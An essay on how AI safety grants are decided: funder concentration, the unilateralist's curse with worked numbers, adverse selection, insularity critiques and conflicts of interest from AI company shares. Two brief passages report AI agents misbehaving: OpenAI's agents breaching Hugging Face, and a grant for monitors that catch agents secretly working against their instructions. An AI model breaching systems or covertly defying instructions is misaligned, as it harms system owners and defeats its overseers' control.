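The skill may be easier to acquire than the notice implies. Luke Muehlhauser, whose team at Coefficient handled AI governance and policy, has written that generalist grantmaking jobs often suit people straight out of university. Four of his recruits moved large sums within their first 18 months. But he could hire only so many beginners before he needed more experienced managers to supervise them. If supervision is the scarce resource, new grantmakers will learn faster at an established funder than at a new one, which favours expanding existing funders.

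Experienced grantmakers also know many of the applicants and can draw on what they learned from working with them. Karnofsky shared a house with friends who had similar interests, and he went as far as refusing to bar friends from advising him or seeking grants. He argued that if a handful of projects account for most of a funder's impact, excluding the people who best share its values could mean losing one of those projects.

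He accepted that friendship can distort judgement. Staff were to disclose their connections to decision-makers, look for the best counter-arguments and consult colleagues without such ties. Outsiders cannot easily check how well this works, because in August 2017 the organisation stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with the groups it supports.

### Harmful projects and the unilateralist's curse

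Some projects do harm, and having more funders gives a harmful project more chances to get funded. *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (Linch, 2023) describes an application to the Long-Term Future Fund that had several endorsements, but the fund's managers could not distinguish the project from ordinary research on making AI more capable. In a reply to the post, Jeff Kaufman pointed out that a start-up investor can lose only the money invested, while a grant can leave the world worse off. His example was a grant for public outreach by someone combative and unconvincing.

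*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that such mistakes become more likely as more people gain the power to act alone, even if they all want the best for everyone. When any one person can start a project, the decision falls to whoever rates it most highly, and that person is also the most likely to have overrated it. Auctions have the same problem, because the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

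If each of $N$ funders independently has a probability $p$ of wrongly backing a harmful project, the probability that at least one of them does so is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^N$$

If each funder independently has a 5% chance of mistakenly backing a harmful project, the chance that at least one of ten funders backs it is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%.

By the same arithmetic, having many funders also helps good projects. If each funder has a 70% chance of overlooking a good project, the chance that all ten overlook it is only $0.7^{10}$, or 3%. Bostrom and colleagues saw no problem with many independent actors when an initiative is good, since somebody will almost certainly take it up.

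Which effect matters more depends on how common harmful projects are and how much damage they do. In an example with 100 projects, 20 are good, 5 are harmful and 75 achieve nothing. Each good project is worth 1, and the error rates are still 70% and 5%. The table gives the average total value of the funded projects, ignoring what the grants cost.

| Damage done by each harmful project | One funder | Three funders | Six funders | Ten funders |
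|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8 | 12.4 | 16.3 | 17.4 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 9.6 | 11.0 | 9.4 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 4.4 | −0.6 |

The first few extra funders help in every row because they fund many good projects that a lone funder would have missed. After that, few good projects remain unfunded, while the risk of backing a harmful one keeps growing. If a harmful project does five times as much harm as a good one does good, having six funders is best. Having a single funder is best only once the harm is about 18 times as large as the good. These figures depend on invented error rates, but they show that a belief in serious harm can justify having fewer funders without justifying only one.

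Manifund's founder, Austin Chen, disagreed with Kaufman about how serious the harm is likely to be. He compared two hypothetical sets of 100 projects. In the first, one project does 1,000 units of good, four do 100 units of harm each, and the rest do nothing, so funding all of them yields a net gain of 600. In the second, two projects do 1,000 units of good each and three do 1,000 units of harm each, so funding all of them yields a net loss of 1,000 and careful screening is worthwhile. Chen's intuition was that the best projects do far more good than the worst do harm, and that the best often look unpromising at first. His prediction-market company, Manifold, got money only after two other funders had turned it down. Neither he nor Kaufman had data on how often AI safety grants do harm, or how much.

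A bad project also does less damage if someone can stop it later. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, noted that a researcher who finds a promising drug molecule with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the danger. Society also gains when entrepreneurs try ideas that most people think are worthless. He thought the curse mattered most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he put future AI in all three categories. By this reasoning, funders can take chances on an odd theoretical project, which other researchers can ignore if it fails, but should be careful with one that might publish a dangerous method.

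*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* rejects a general rule of caution. It argues that loyalty, fear of punishment and the difficulty of finding better ideas already hold people back from acting alone, and that opponents of a project should name the specific harm they expect. Bostrom and colleagues had already accepted that mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed often brought about progress, but suspected that such successes are easier to remember than failures.

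### What happens when funders defer to one another

Bostrom and colleagues suggested that people can counter the unilateralist's curse by pooling their information, voting, or demanding a higher standard before acting alone. In their model, majority voting came close to the result of perfect knowledge. In one version of the model, projects vary in value around zero with a standard deviation of one, and each person's estimate has an error of the same size. With two people able to act, each should go ahead only if their estimate exceeds 0.54, and with four the threshold rises to 1. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* likewise argues that people who allow for their own fallibility can largely avoid the problem.

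These remedies have a drawback for anyone who believes in hits-based giving. A majority vote among funders brings back decision by committee, which Karnofsky wanted to avoid, and a higher threshold excludes some unusual good projects along with the harmful ones. If any one person can block a project, too few good projects go ahead, which is the reverse of the unilateralist's curse. The veto that each manager of the Long-Term Future Fund once held carried this risk.

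Deference also reduces both the danger and the benefit of having many funders. If nine of ten funders copy the tenth, the group makes the same mistakes as a single funder, backing a harmful project 5% of the time and missing a good one 70% of the time. If the ten divide into two camps that each follow one leader, the figures are about 10% and 49%. A reader of *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* made the related point that a large majority who all took their view from the same guru have contributed only one opinion.

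### Applicants whom other funders have refused

Adverse selection here means that projects seeking a new funder are worse on average than they look, because better-informed funders have already turned many of them down. Karnofsky warned in 2016 that a funder who acts on superficial enthusiasm will tend to fund projects that others refused for good reasons. Linch described how this happens, using disguised cases mostly from the Long-Term Future Fund. Many of those projects later got money from another funder.

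Linch describes applications in which a new donor would have seen little wrong. In one, an academic proposed what looked like a new line of safety research, but a scientist in a neighbouring field told Linch that it was a common one. Other applicants had produced nothing, or only mediocre work, with an earlier grant, and some had faked data or committed plagiarism. Several donors had funded a project because they were sure the Long-Term Future Fund would support it, when the fund had already refused. The fund's managers often could not publish their reasons, which might rest on confidential information or humiliate the applicant.

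Linch chose the cases partly because they illustrated risks, so they do not show how common such problems are. Linch says most refusals came from a judgement that the likely results did not justify the cost. Linch also included a mistake, in which another funder backed an applicant before Linch could finish looking into some concerns, none of which proved justified.

How strongly a refusal counts against a project depends on how good the first funder's judgement is. Suppose 20% of all applicants have good projects, and an informed funder wrongly backs 5% of the others. If it also overlooks 70% of the good ones, then 16% of the applicants it refuses have good projects, which is not much below the original 20%. If it overlooks only 20%, the share falls to 5%. The warning about adverse selection is therefore strong only if the established funders miss few good projects. This is hard to reconcile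 with the claim that the best ideas are the ones most experts fail to recognise.

Funders can also refuse a project for reasons unrelated to its merit. In *lukeprog's Quick takes*, Muehlhauser (posting as lukeprog, 2024) wrote that Coefficient declined most of the opportunities it came across, for many different reasons, and that most outside guesses about those reasons were wrong. Often the project was good but another funder suited it better, or the team had other priorities that quarter. A donor would be wrong to treat such a refusal as a warning.

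Funders can reduce adverse selection by talking to one another, and by 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund and one Coefficient team had been doing so fairly regularly for about a year. Chen said that Manifund had checked with other funders on only two of its roughly 20 grants, because each check takes time. Another reader objected that private exchanges would spread weak opinions about people who could not answer them. Linch replied that funders should share evidence the next funder could not easily obtain, such as serious character problems or an outside expert's assessment, but not the mere fact that an application had fallen below their funding bar. This would let funders learn from one another and still make their own judgements.

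### Funding people who disagree

Critics say that a few funders who trust their own judgement will end up supporting people who think like them. In the same 2024 post, Muehlhauser replied that Coefficient had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it about basic premises, including whether AI poses a catastrophic risk. Its grantees often argued for different policies, sometimes nearly opposite ones, and several regularly criticised leading AI companies. He also hoped that more large funders with different strategies would enter the field.

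He linked to an example to support the first claim, and later added a colleague's list of statements by staff and grantees criticising AI companies. The list wrongly included writers from Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox that Coefficient had not funded, and he corrected this when a reader questioned it. The remaining examples show that people can criticise AI companies and still receive Coefficient's money. But the colleague picked convenient examples, so they cannot show how much of the money goes to critics, or whether critics are less likely than others to get a grant.

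Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported a more recent case that went beyond public statements. Redwood Research, one of Coefficient's grantees, had investigated the breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Good Ventures holds no stake in OpenAI, so an investigation of Anthropic would have been a harder test.

Criticising an AI company is also different from criticising the funder. One person who replied to Muehlhauser agreed that Coefficient's staff were happy to work with their critics, but thought anyone who publicly attacked Good Ventures or Moskovitz might find it harder to get a grant. That was a guess, and nothing in Muehlhauser's list addressed it. Muehlhauser did acknowledge that Good Ventures had told Coefficient it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, and that Coefficient recommended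 such projects to other donors.

### How to test the view

If expert funders choose well, the projects they support should do better than the ones they refuse. A fair test would compare supported projects with refused projects that found money elsewhere, since a project with no money may fail for that reason alone. Linch's cases suggest that many refused projects do find money elsewhere. If adverse selection is strong, those projects should also do worse than projects that nobody refused.

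If informal knowledge helps funders choose well, grantmakers who know the applicants should predict results more accurately than grantmakers who see only the written proposals with the names removed. A funder could test this by having both groups rate the same applications and comparing their ratings with the later results. If the first group does no better, knowing the applicants is making grantmakers more confident without making them more accurate.

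Eight months after Karnofsky's essay, Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get*, proposed a study to count the successes and offered $1,500 to anyone who would carry it out. Funders' own assessments are much less informative. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, a former chair's best guess was that the fund had done good, partly because it made small grants to individuals when few others did.

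Large successes would be a poor measure for these tests because they should be rare if the theory is right. If 5% of funded projects were large successes, compared with 2.5% of refused projects that found money elsewhere, a study would need about 900 projects in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is more than the total number of grants the Long-Term Future Fund has made. Researchers could learn more from common outcomes, such as whether grantees finished the work or whether specialists thought it was good without knowing who had funded it.

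## The case that too few people, too closely connected, decide

Critics of how funders allocate AI safety money fall into two groups. Insiders share the funders' worry about catastrophe and think the money could do more to prevent one. Outsiders, many of them social scientists or researchers in AI ethics (the study of harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination), doubt the worry or the priority it gets, and see the money as a way of spreading that worry. A reform that pleased one group could easily annoy the other. For example, many insiders would welcome funders hiring people with political experience and paying for more advocacy, but an outsider might think this made matters worse.

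### When the main funder declines

Insiders complain that one funder's views determine which organisations can exist. Founders have to pay salaries before they have any work to show, and few funders can pay for a staff of twenty. Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Coefficient helped Redwood Research get started and still funds it. An idea that Coefficient dislikes may never be developed far enough for anyone to judge the results.

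Coefficient Giving has documented part of this problem itself. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) describes outstanding opportunities that its staff identified but Good Ventures chose not to pursue. Its example, like Muehlhauser's, is conservative work on AI policy. In such cases, the work had to seek money elsewhere because of the donors' preferences, even though the grantmakers liked it.

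Coefficient Giving says it can typically point outside donors to opportunities 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants, the ones it would make with its last dollar. If a budget is divided well, the last dollar does about as much good in one place as in another, because otherwise moving money would help. A gap this large suggests that a good deal of valuable work lacks money because of who the main donor is. But Coefficient Giving was recruiting donors when it gave this estimate, and it didn't show how it calculated it.

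Part of the gap also has nothing to do with Good Ventures' tastes. Many grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source, so a dollar from someone else lets them accept roughly one more from Good Ventures. Suppose the last dollar that Good Ventures spends elsewhere is worth 1, and a dollar to one of these grantees is worth $v$. An outside donor's dollar brings in a second dollar from Good Ventures, which would otherwise have done 1 unit of good. The outside dollar therefore adds

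$$v + (v-1) = 2v-1$$

For this to be between 2 and 5, $v$ must be between 1.5 and 3. If all of the gap arose this way, the neglected grantees would be 1.5 to 3 times as good as Good Ventures' marginal ones, which is still a large difference.

Dependence might also make people reluctant to criticise the funder. *Ozzie Gooen's Shortform* describes a hypothetical case in which someone in the effective altruism community writes a post that upsets a member of Coefficient's staff, who quietly takes a dislike to them and later doesn't fund them. The writer never finds out. Staff can discuss such things in private, while people in the community mostly rely on a public forum. A real case would be very hard to document, since the applicant couldn't tell a grudge from an ordinary refusal.

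The other worry among insiders is that grantmakers and grantees belong to one social circle. Open Philanthropy conceded in 2016 that its approach risked leaving decisions to an intellectually insulated group who reinforce one another's views. It added that the risk of staff not being objective is much greater when the case for a grant is hard to separate from the relationships around it. The Long-Term Future Fund has a rule on romantic ties. For other ties, one of its managers described a working norm in which fund managers would very likely withdraw from a decision if they shared an employer or home with the applicant, would probably withdraw if they were close friends, and would otherwise only disclose the connection. Under this norm, a manager and an applicant who know each other mainly because they admire each other's papers would usually only have to be disclosed as connected, even though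 that kind of tie may have the most influence on which work looks worthwhile and which looks strange.

### A count of grantmakers' careers

In 2025 the executive director of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, made the most detailed version of this argument in seven posts on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. He estimated that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and thought the ratio should be reversed. Research can help work out what a law should contain, but it has little political power. He listed eleven policies that academics had proposed, often several years earlier, but that nobody had drafted in detail or taken to legislators. He found it odd that funders kept paying for more ideas when good ones were already going unused.

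He attributed this to the funders' staff being mostly researchers themselves. To check, he went through the LinkedIn profiles and official biographies of people who worked on AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He counted people as advocacy experts if they had the equivalent of several years' full-time work in politics or government after college, including at least one job that involved persuading others to adopt a position. Research on AI policy did not count, even at a think tank in Washington. He gave half weight to unclear cases and 15% weight to people whose internships and side projects added up to about a year. He counted some people partly as advocates and partly as researchers.

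| Background | People | Counted as advocates | Counted as researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear advocacy expertise | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Close calls | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Minor political experience | 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Mainly academic-style research | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 31 | 5 | 19 |

Nineteen divided by five is 3.8, or almost four researchers for each advocate. The weights are his own, and other reasonable choices change the ratio a lot. Counting only the clear cases gives 15 to 1. Counting every close call entirely as an advocate gives 16.5 to 7.5, or 2.2 to 1. Researchers outnumber advocates either way, but the figure of four is unreliable.

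Some of his other choices probably raised the ratio. He grouped recent graduates with the researchers, reasoning that academia had shaped most of their experience. He focused on a funder's governance staff when he could identify them. Otherwise he counted everyone who evaluates grants, which may have included people who choose technical projects and have little need for political experience. He left out the Survival and Flourishing Fund's anonymous evaluators, whose backgrounds could have moved the ratio in either direction. Posts that Longview had not yet filled were another close call.

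The author had a large stake in the question. Open Philanthropy had recently decided not to fund his organisation, which he used as an example of advocacy that funders had turned down without a proper explanation. But he disclosed the refusal, and he sent drafts to all five funders a week before publishing. Several corrected factual errors, so the count had at least some checking from people with a reason to dispute it. None gave him an explanation he found satisfactory.

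The evidence that staff careers influence grants is much weaker than the count of those careers. He said that funders made about three research grants for every advocacy grant, which is close to the ratio among their staff. But a funder that had already decided research mattered more would hire researchers, and the two ratios would then match without any bias. American tax law also limits the lobbying that a private foundation may pay for, regardless of who works there. Comparing the five funders with one another would be more informative. He rated the Survival and Flourishing Fund above average for political expertise, so if his explanation is right, that fund should give advocacy a larger share of its money than the others do.

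Funders do consult outsiders with political experience. He replied that many of these advisers were junior, some of them first-time congressional fellows new to Washington, and that staff could ignore their advice without consequence. He based the claim that they were junior on private conversations, so it remains an allegation. The funders had also started to hire experts. Open Philanthropy took on a governance expert in April 2025, and Longview advertised for an AI policy expert that June. One grant manager told him that public complaints like his would make such people harder to recruit.

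In the last post he reported that he could find nobody on these teams who had been a grantmaker at a traditional foundation. He had spent five years helping to run grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 counties, where independent judges scored each application against published criteria and everyone could see the results. For example, a rehousing programme could earn up to three points for enrolling clients in health insurance and up to eight for providing as many apartments as it had pledged. AI safety funders had never told him how many bills his group should have helped to edit for $2m, or how many officials it should have met.

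He wanted grantmakers to assign points in a similar way, with the freedom to override the total if they explained why. This would at least make them notice their own preferences. But as he acknowledged, AI governance gives funders very little feedback, so they would be guessing at the weights. They can't count results the way a rehousing programme counts apartments, and nobody knows how many meetings with congressional staff are worth one good research paper.

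### Washington's small advocacy field

In July 2026 Leicht complained in *The Flood* of a different shortage, that of advocacy groups to fund. He expects many employees of AI companies to become rich when their companies go public and to want to spend some of the money on AI policy, but to find only a handful of groups in Washington, most of which follow the same strategy.

Leicht's main example is a draft bill from US Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. It would turn the most ambitious state laws on advanced AI into a federal law, make them easier to enforce, and strengthen the government's centre for AI standards. In exchange, it would override many state laws on AI development, as the industry has long wanted. Prominent safety groups rejected it forcefully. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran an advertising campaign against Trahan that, by his account, ignored what the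 bill would do for safety.

Leicht thinks the groups had bet on getting a better deal if they waited, and on joining a very broad alliance to protect state laws. Many of their allies, such as labour unions and child safety groups, would never give up those laws in return for rules on advanced AI alone. He finds both bets reasonable, but he worries about the lesson for politicians who care about safety and disagree with the alliance on other subjects. A politician who proposes a compromise may now face a hostile campaign and have nobody with money to defend the proposal.

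He does not blame the groups, since any organisation has to pick a strategy. The problem is that hardly anyone is in a position to try a different one. When Anthropic looked for a political organisation to fund, it had only a few established groups with credible leaders to choose from. The new money will bring those groups connections and a track record, which will help them raise more.

Leicht admits that he is somewhat biased because he liked the draft, and that it was probably never going to pass. One bill is weak evidence, and the motives he describes are his own interpretation. But his argument holds even if the groups were right about the bill. Having a few rivals would do the field some harm if the groups' strategy is right, but if it is wrong, the field currently has no one else to fall back on.

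The reform proposed in the EA Forum series would not resolve his complaint, because funders could hire advocates who might then support ten more groups with the same strategy. New donors might not resolve it either, if they all gave to the same few organisations. Coefficient Giving makes the related point that a right-of-centre group benefits from having an identifiably right-of-centre funder, and a group that works on European policy from having a European one. A single donor could therefore be the wrong funder for most of these groups even if it agreed with all of them.

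### The outsiders' case

The insiders' critics and defenders mostly take the field's basic aims for granted. Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, asked where those aims come from and why people stay attached to them. They argue that effective altruists and others worried about human extinction have merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares values and methods of producing knowledge. They traced this through online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions.

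They describe a hypothetical computer science student to show how these fit together. The student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about the dangers of very capable AI, and follows the debates on web forums. Through these discussions, the student gets a job at a company that builds language models. In the evenings the student reads safety papers posted on the same forums, and eventually realises that one community has shaped both career and private life. Donations help pay for this community's work, and its members take its ideas with them into companies, universities and policy organisations.

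If Ahmed and colleagues are right, rules about conflicts of interest will not remove the bias, and removing names from proposals would not help much either. A grantmaker who had never met the applicants could still prefer those who had read the same books and used the same vocabulary, because the grantmaker's idea of good work came from the same community.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study as an ethnography based on observing forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed also mentioned what seems to be a separate study, which asked people what it means to work on alignment. Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, lists two collaborations, one on the field's culture and another on the working practices of alignment researchers.

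The study's starting point affects how widely its conclusions apply. Ahmed told Overthink that the team began with the FTX Future Fund, the charity of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. He was a committed effective altruist, so starting from his grants was likely to turn up other effective altruists. A team that started from the National Science Foundation's grants might have found a looser group. Ahmed and colleagues also chose not to examine parallel communities in depth, so they cannot show that AI safety is more closed than other fields, which have their own textbooks, prizes and gossip. Across more than 6,000 papers on AI safety and AI ethics, researchers in each field connect mostly with their own side, and the links between the two are fragile. This is some evidence that AI safety is closed, but it also applies to AI ethics, the critics' field.

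The paper appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), one of the issue's editors, Jenna Burrell, said that the contributors had reviewed one another's work. Her co-editor, Jacob Metcalf, said they wanted a supportive process because reviewers elsewhere had objected to papers that criticised the power of people in computing. The editors' frustration may have been justified, but authors who share a point of view and review one another's papers are open to much the same criticism they make of AI safety.

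Ahmed's observations suggest that funding can also open the community to outsiders. She told Hendrix that some computer science professors took Future Fund grants to take a term off from teaching, and saw them as just another grant. Others wore the effective altruists' merchandise and said they liked the people but not all of the ideas. She saw this as a sign of the movement's spreading influence, but it could equally mean that a rich funder had given work to people who did not share its beliefs.

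Outsiders and insiders disagree most clearly about politics. Metcalf complained that nonprofits linked to effective altruism spend $10m a year on congressional fellowships, leaving less room for other views, while the complaint in the EA Forum series was that the field has almost no political strength. Both could be partly right, because a fellow who advises a member of Congress may influence how the office thinks about AI but is not there to campaign for a bill.

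*Whose Safety?* (2026) goes further, describing AI safety as a dynamic but insular community that grew up mainly outside universities and has overlapping funding networks. It draws on work by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who trace the field's ideas back to eugenics. Even if that history is correct, we can't tell from it whether today's grantmakers choose badly. The paper also objects that AI companies write their safety rules internally, without democratic deliberation or community consultation, and this objection is more relevant to who decides.

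Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, objects to large-scale philanthropy on similar grounds. In Asterisk's discussion *What should we do about all this AI money?*, he argued that a donor who uses private wealth to influence public life is exercising power, which the public should scrutinise. He would accept a donor who pays for long experiments and then asks elected governments to adopt the successful ones. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, replied that this leaves too little room for people to act on their own idea of the good. He added that many of the people philanthropy helps, such as the beneficiaries of a malaria vaccine, do not vote in US elections and have no say in American politics.

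Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, disputes that the field is insular. He points out that its members come from many countries and disciplines, and that some of them build AI systems and would lose from strict regulation. This is a fair answer to the charge that AI safety is a fringe group. It does less to answer the complaint about funding, because people from many countries can all depend on the same foundation. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes both advantages and drawbacks of the separate institutions that safety researchers have built. Working outside academia lets researchers escape its baggage, but they may also lose some of its strengths.

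### A collapse, a withdrawal and a delay

A field that depends on a few funders is in trouble if one of them fails, changes its mind or makes a mistake. All three have happened in AI safety since 2022.

The FTX Future Fund, which had given AI safety an estimated $32m in about half a year, dissolved after Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, went bankrupt in November 2022. Its wider programme had supported organisations, research, media projects and individuals, and recipients counting on further payments had to look elsewhere. They also faced a risk that an ordinary funder's closure would not bring, of having to return money they had already received, because creditors can sometimes recover gifts made by a bankrupt company.

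How long a grantee can survive such a loss depends on its reserves and on the share of its income that came from the lost funder. If the reserves would cover $r$ months of its full spending, and the lost funder supplied a share $f$ of its budget, the reserves last

$$T = \frac{r}{f}$$

months. With six months' reserves, an organisation that got 80% of its budget from the lost funder has seven and a half months to replace the money. One that got 40% has fifteen months. A round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund takes six to eight months, so the first organisation has time for about one application there and the second for about two.

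The Future Fund's collapse complicates the case against concentration because the fund, while it lasted, was a second large funder that made the field less dependent on Open Philanthropy. Grantees suffered because the fortune behind it was unsound and disappeared all at once. Its failure then gave the remaining funders' decisions more weight.

The field as a whole survived. In 2022 Ahmed wondered whether the community would still exist in a year, but by 2024 she told Hendrix that it was bigger than ever. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the research charity Wild Animal Initiative, said in an Associated Press story carried by KSL that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. But a field can recover even if many of the people who lost grants do not return.

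Good Ventures' withdrawal from some areas in 2024 was a different kind of loss, because the donors still had the money. Coefficient Giving confirms that what Good Ventures will fund has changed over time, but it gives no dates, sums or list of former grantees. Its only example of what the donors would refuse is conservative policy groups, so a founder cannot tell from its statement which other projects they would turn down. It also does not explain the donors' reasons, so any explanations from grantees and rivals are their own interpretations.

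When a solvent funder stops supporting a group, the next donor may suspect that the funder learned something bad about it. The Future Fund's grantees didn't face this suspicion, because everyone knew they had lost their money to a bankruptcy that wasn't their fault. Coefficient reduces the suspicion by saying publicly that Good Ventures declines some excellent work. The case for trusting expert grantmakers doesn't justify these refusals, since the experts wanted the work to go ahead.

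Of the three, the delay is the best documented as a mistake, because the funder itself reported it. Coefficient Giving wrote that it had been slow to act on its view that more capable AI made technical safety research more valuable, and that it was still catching up in 2025. It was glad that another funder, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had been supporting such work independently in the meantime. Coefficient's AI safety commitments more than doubled in 2025, but the totals include policy and training, so they do not show how much technical work the delay had held back. The people most affected may never have known, because Coefficient finds most of its grantees itself and would have contacted fewer of them.

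The cost of such a mistake grows with the funder's share of the field. If a funder that supplies 70% of the money spends a fifth less than it should, the field loses 14% of its potential funding. The same mistake by a funder with a 10% share costs the field only 2%. The delay therefore supports the complaint about concentration but not the one about friendship, because nothing in Coefficient's account suggests that personal ties contributed to it. Coefficient also had a reason to make the admission, which appeared in an appeal for more donors.

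### Coefficient's reply

Coefficient Giving accepts much of the insiders' case. In its October 2025 statement, it called itself and Good Ventures "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and said that other funders could correct its blind spots and make new bets. It sometimes matches other donors' gifts dollar for dollar to help grantees find a wider range of supporters. It also welcomed that Longview and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund advise donors independently of it.

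Coefficient Giving already gets some of its money from other donors. They gave more than $200m in 2025, about a fifth of the total of over $1bn it reported for the year across all its causes.

Adding donors does not necessarily add independent judgement. Coefficient advises more than 20 individual donors who give significant amounts to AI safety. Suppose one funder gives 70% of a field's money and three others give 10% each. The effective number of funders is then 1.9. If two of the smaller funders follow the largest one's advice, one team in effect decides 90% of the spending, and the effective number of deciders falls to 1/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 1.2.

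At a 9 July 2026 event published by Asterisk, the moderator asked Berger how much the new AI donors would rely on existing organisations. He expected some deference to groups like his, but "well under 50 percent". About half the coming money belonged to the OpenAI Foundation, which would make its own decisions. He did not expect Coefficient to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role", and thought insular conversations in Silicon Valley made it look more central than it was. Coefficient had been about one-tenth the size of the Gates Foundation the year before.

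Berger was talking about philanthropy in general. A comparison with the Gates Foundation, which is best known for its work on global health, provides very little evidence about Coefficient's share of AI safety funding. Asterisk receives funding from Coefficient, as it disclosed below the conversation.

Donors may come to defer more to large grantmakers. Reich, the critic of big philanthropy, told the audience that, in his experience, rich people in Silicon Valley want their giving to be highly effective, want to spend the money within their lifetimes and want to avoid employing a large staff. They can usually manage only two of the three, so he recommended that they give substantial sums through organisations such as Coefficient. This is sensible advice for someone with a demanding job and no experience of grantmaking, but if many donors follow it, the field could get much more money without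 many more people deciding how to spend it. Suppose that Coefficient decides 70% of the spending today, that new donors double the total, and that they follow Coefficient's advice on 40% of the new money. Its share of the decisions would fall to 55%, but the amount it controlled would rise by more than half.

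## The case that money tied to AI companies distorts the choice

Much of the money expected from new donors will come from shares in AI companies, as did some of the older money. Some critics think this matters more than how many funders there are or whom they know. A funder who gains when AI companies do well has a reason to avoid funding work that would slow or embarrass those companies, and applicants can see that. Industry money reaches safety research through company sponsorship of outside projects, grants from philanthropists who own shares, and gifts of shares from founders and employees.

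### Grants from the companies

The AI Safety Fund is the companies' joint scheme, though philanthropists, including Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences, also paid into it. The Frontier Model Forum announced 11 grantees, chosen from over 100 proposals, who shared more than $5m. The fund had sought proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, synthetic content and the testing of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. One grantee, Apollo Research, received money to build monitors that detect agents secretly working against their instructions.

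At first the Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran the fund. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum took over. The four companies behind the fund also founded the Forum, so their own association now manages grants for research on their products. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped" projects. Such projects can be excellent, but a study of whether anyone should build a certain kind of system would probably not fit.

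OpenAI kept more distance when it gave $7.5m to the British government's Alignment Project in February 2026. The gift was a little over a fifth of the programme's £27m, by the conversion in Business Today. OpenAI promised that its money would not influence the existing selection process, and the programme also covers subjects far from OpenAI's products, such as cryptography and game theory. But the promise covers only one round, and a programme that gets a fifth of its money from one company has some reason to keep that company happy in the hope of another donation.

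Companies also give computing credits. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers researchers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for fine-tuning (further training) existing models. The research must concern open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and the company had just released two. Such credits steer researchers towards the models and methods that the service supports.

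The company's list of suggested topics does little to protect its interests. The company asks how much danger a model adds once it is public, welcomes evidence that lasting safeguards are impossible, and invites proposals on other subjects. But most of the topics seem to assume that companies will keep releasing open models.

An Anthropic program for economists had less separation between funder and selection than any of these. *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI’s economic impact* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that the company's own economists planned to choose 20 to 50 outside researchers, pay them up to $50,000 each and give them free use of its products. The research was on jobs and growth, not safety, but an AI company could choose safety researchers the same way.

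### Funders who own shares

Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz's foundation made a $30m grant to OpenAI in 2017, which gave them at most a reason to want that decision to look good. Moskovitz, however, invested in Anthropic's $124m funding round in 2021, and his stake has since become very valuable.

Tuna told Forbes India that the couple moved their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025 so that any large return would go back into philanthropy, and to dispel the perception of a conflict of interest. Outsiders cannot easily check the arrangement, because the couple have not named the nonprofit. The move stops them from getting richer when Anthropic does well. But they will still have more to give away if the shares rise, and a philanthropist may find it easier to be biased for the sake of good causes than for personal gain.

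This financial interest has probably grown a lot. The $500m estimate dates from mid-November 2025, when Moskovitz's fortune and the couple's foundation totalled about $21bn. According to *Anthropic Aktie*, a German stock-market report, a share cost the equivalent of $14.10 in late summer 2025, while buyers in the November 2026 listing paid $83. If the estimate used the earlier price and the nonprofit has sold nothing, the stake was worth about $2.9bn at the listing. It would have grown from about 2% of the couple's wealth to about 12%, assuming the rest stayed the same. A scandal that cut Anthropic's value by a tenth would have cost their causes $50m in 2025 and $290m at the listing price.

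*Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 newsletter essay, reports that Tallinn led the same 2021 round and is an observer on Anthropic's board. He has described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. His main safeguard is the S-process, which keeps him out of most individual decisions but leaves him a say over the evaluators and the final result. Even evaluators who own no Anthropic stock may hold the view of the company that led him to invest.

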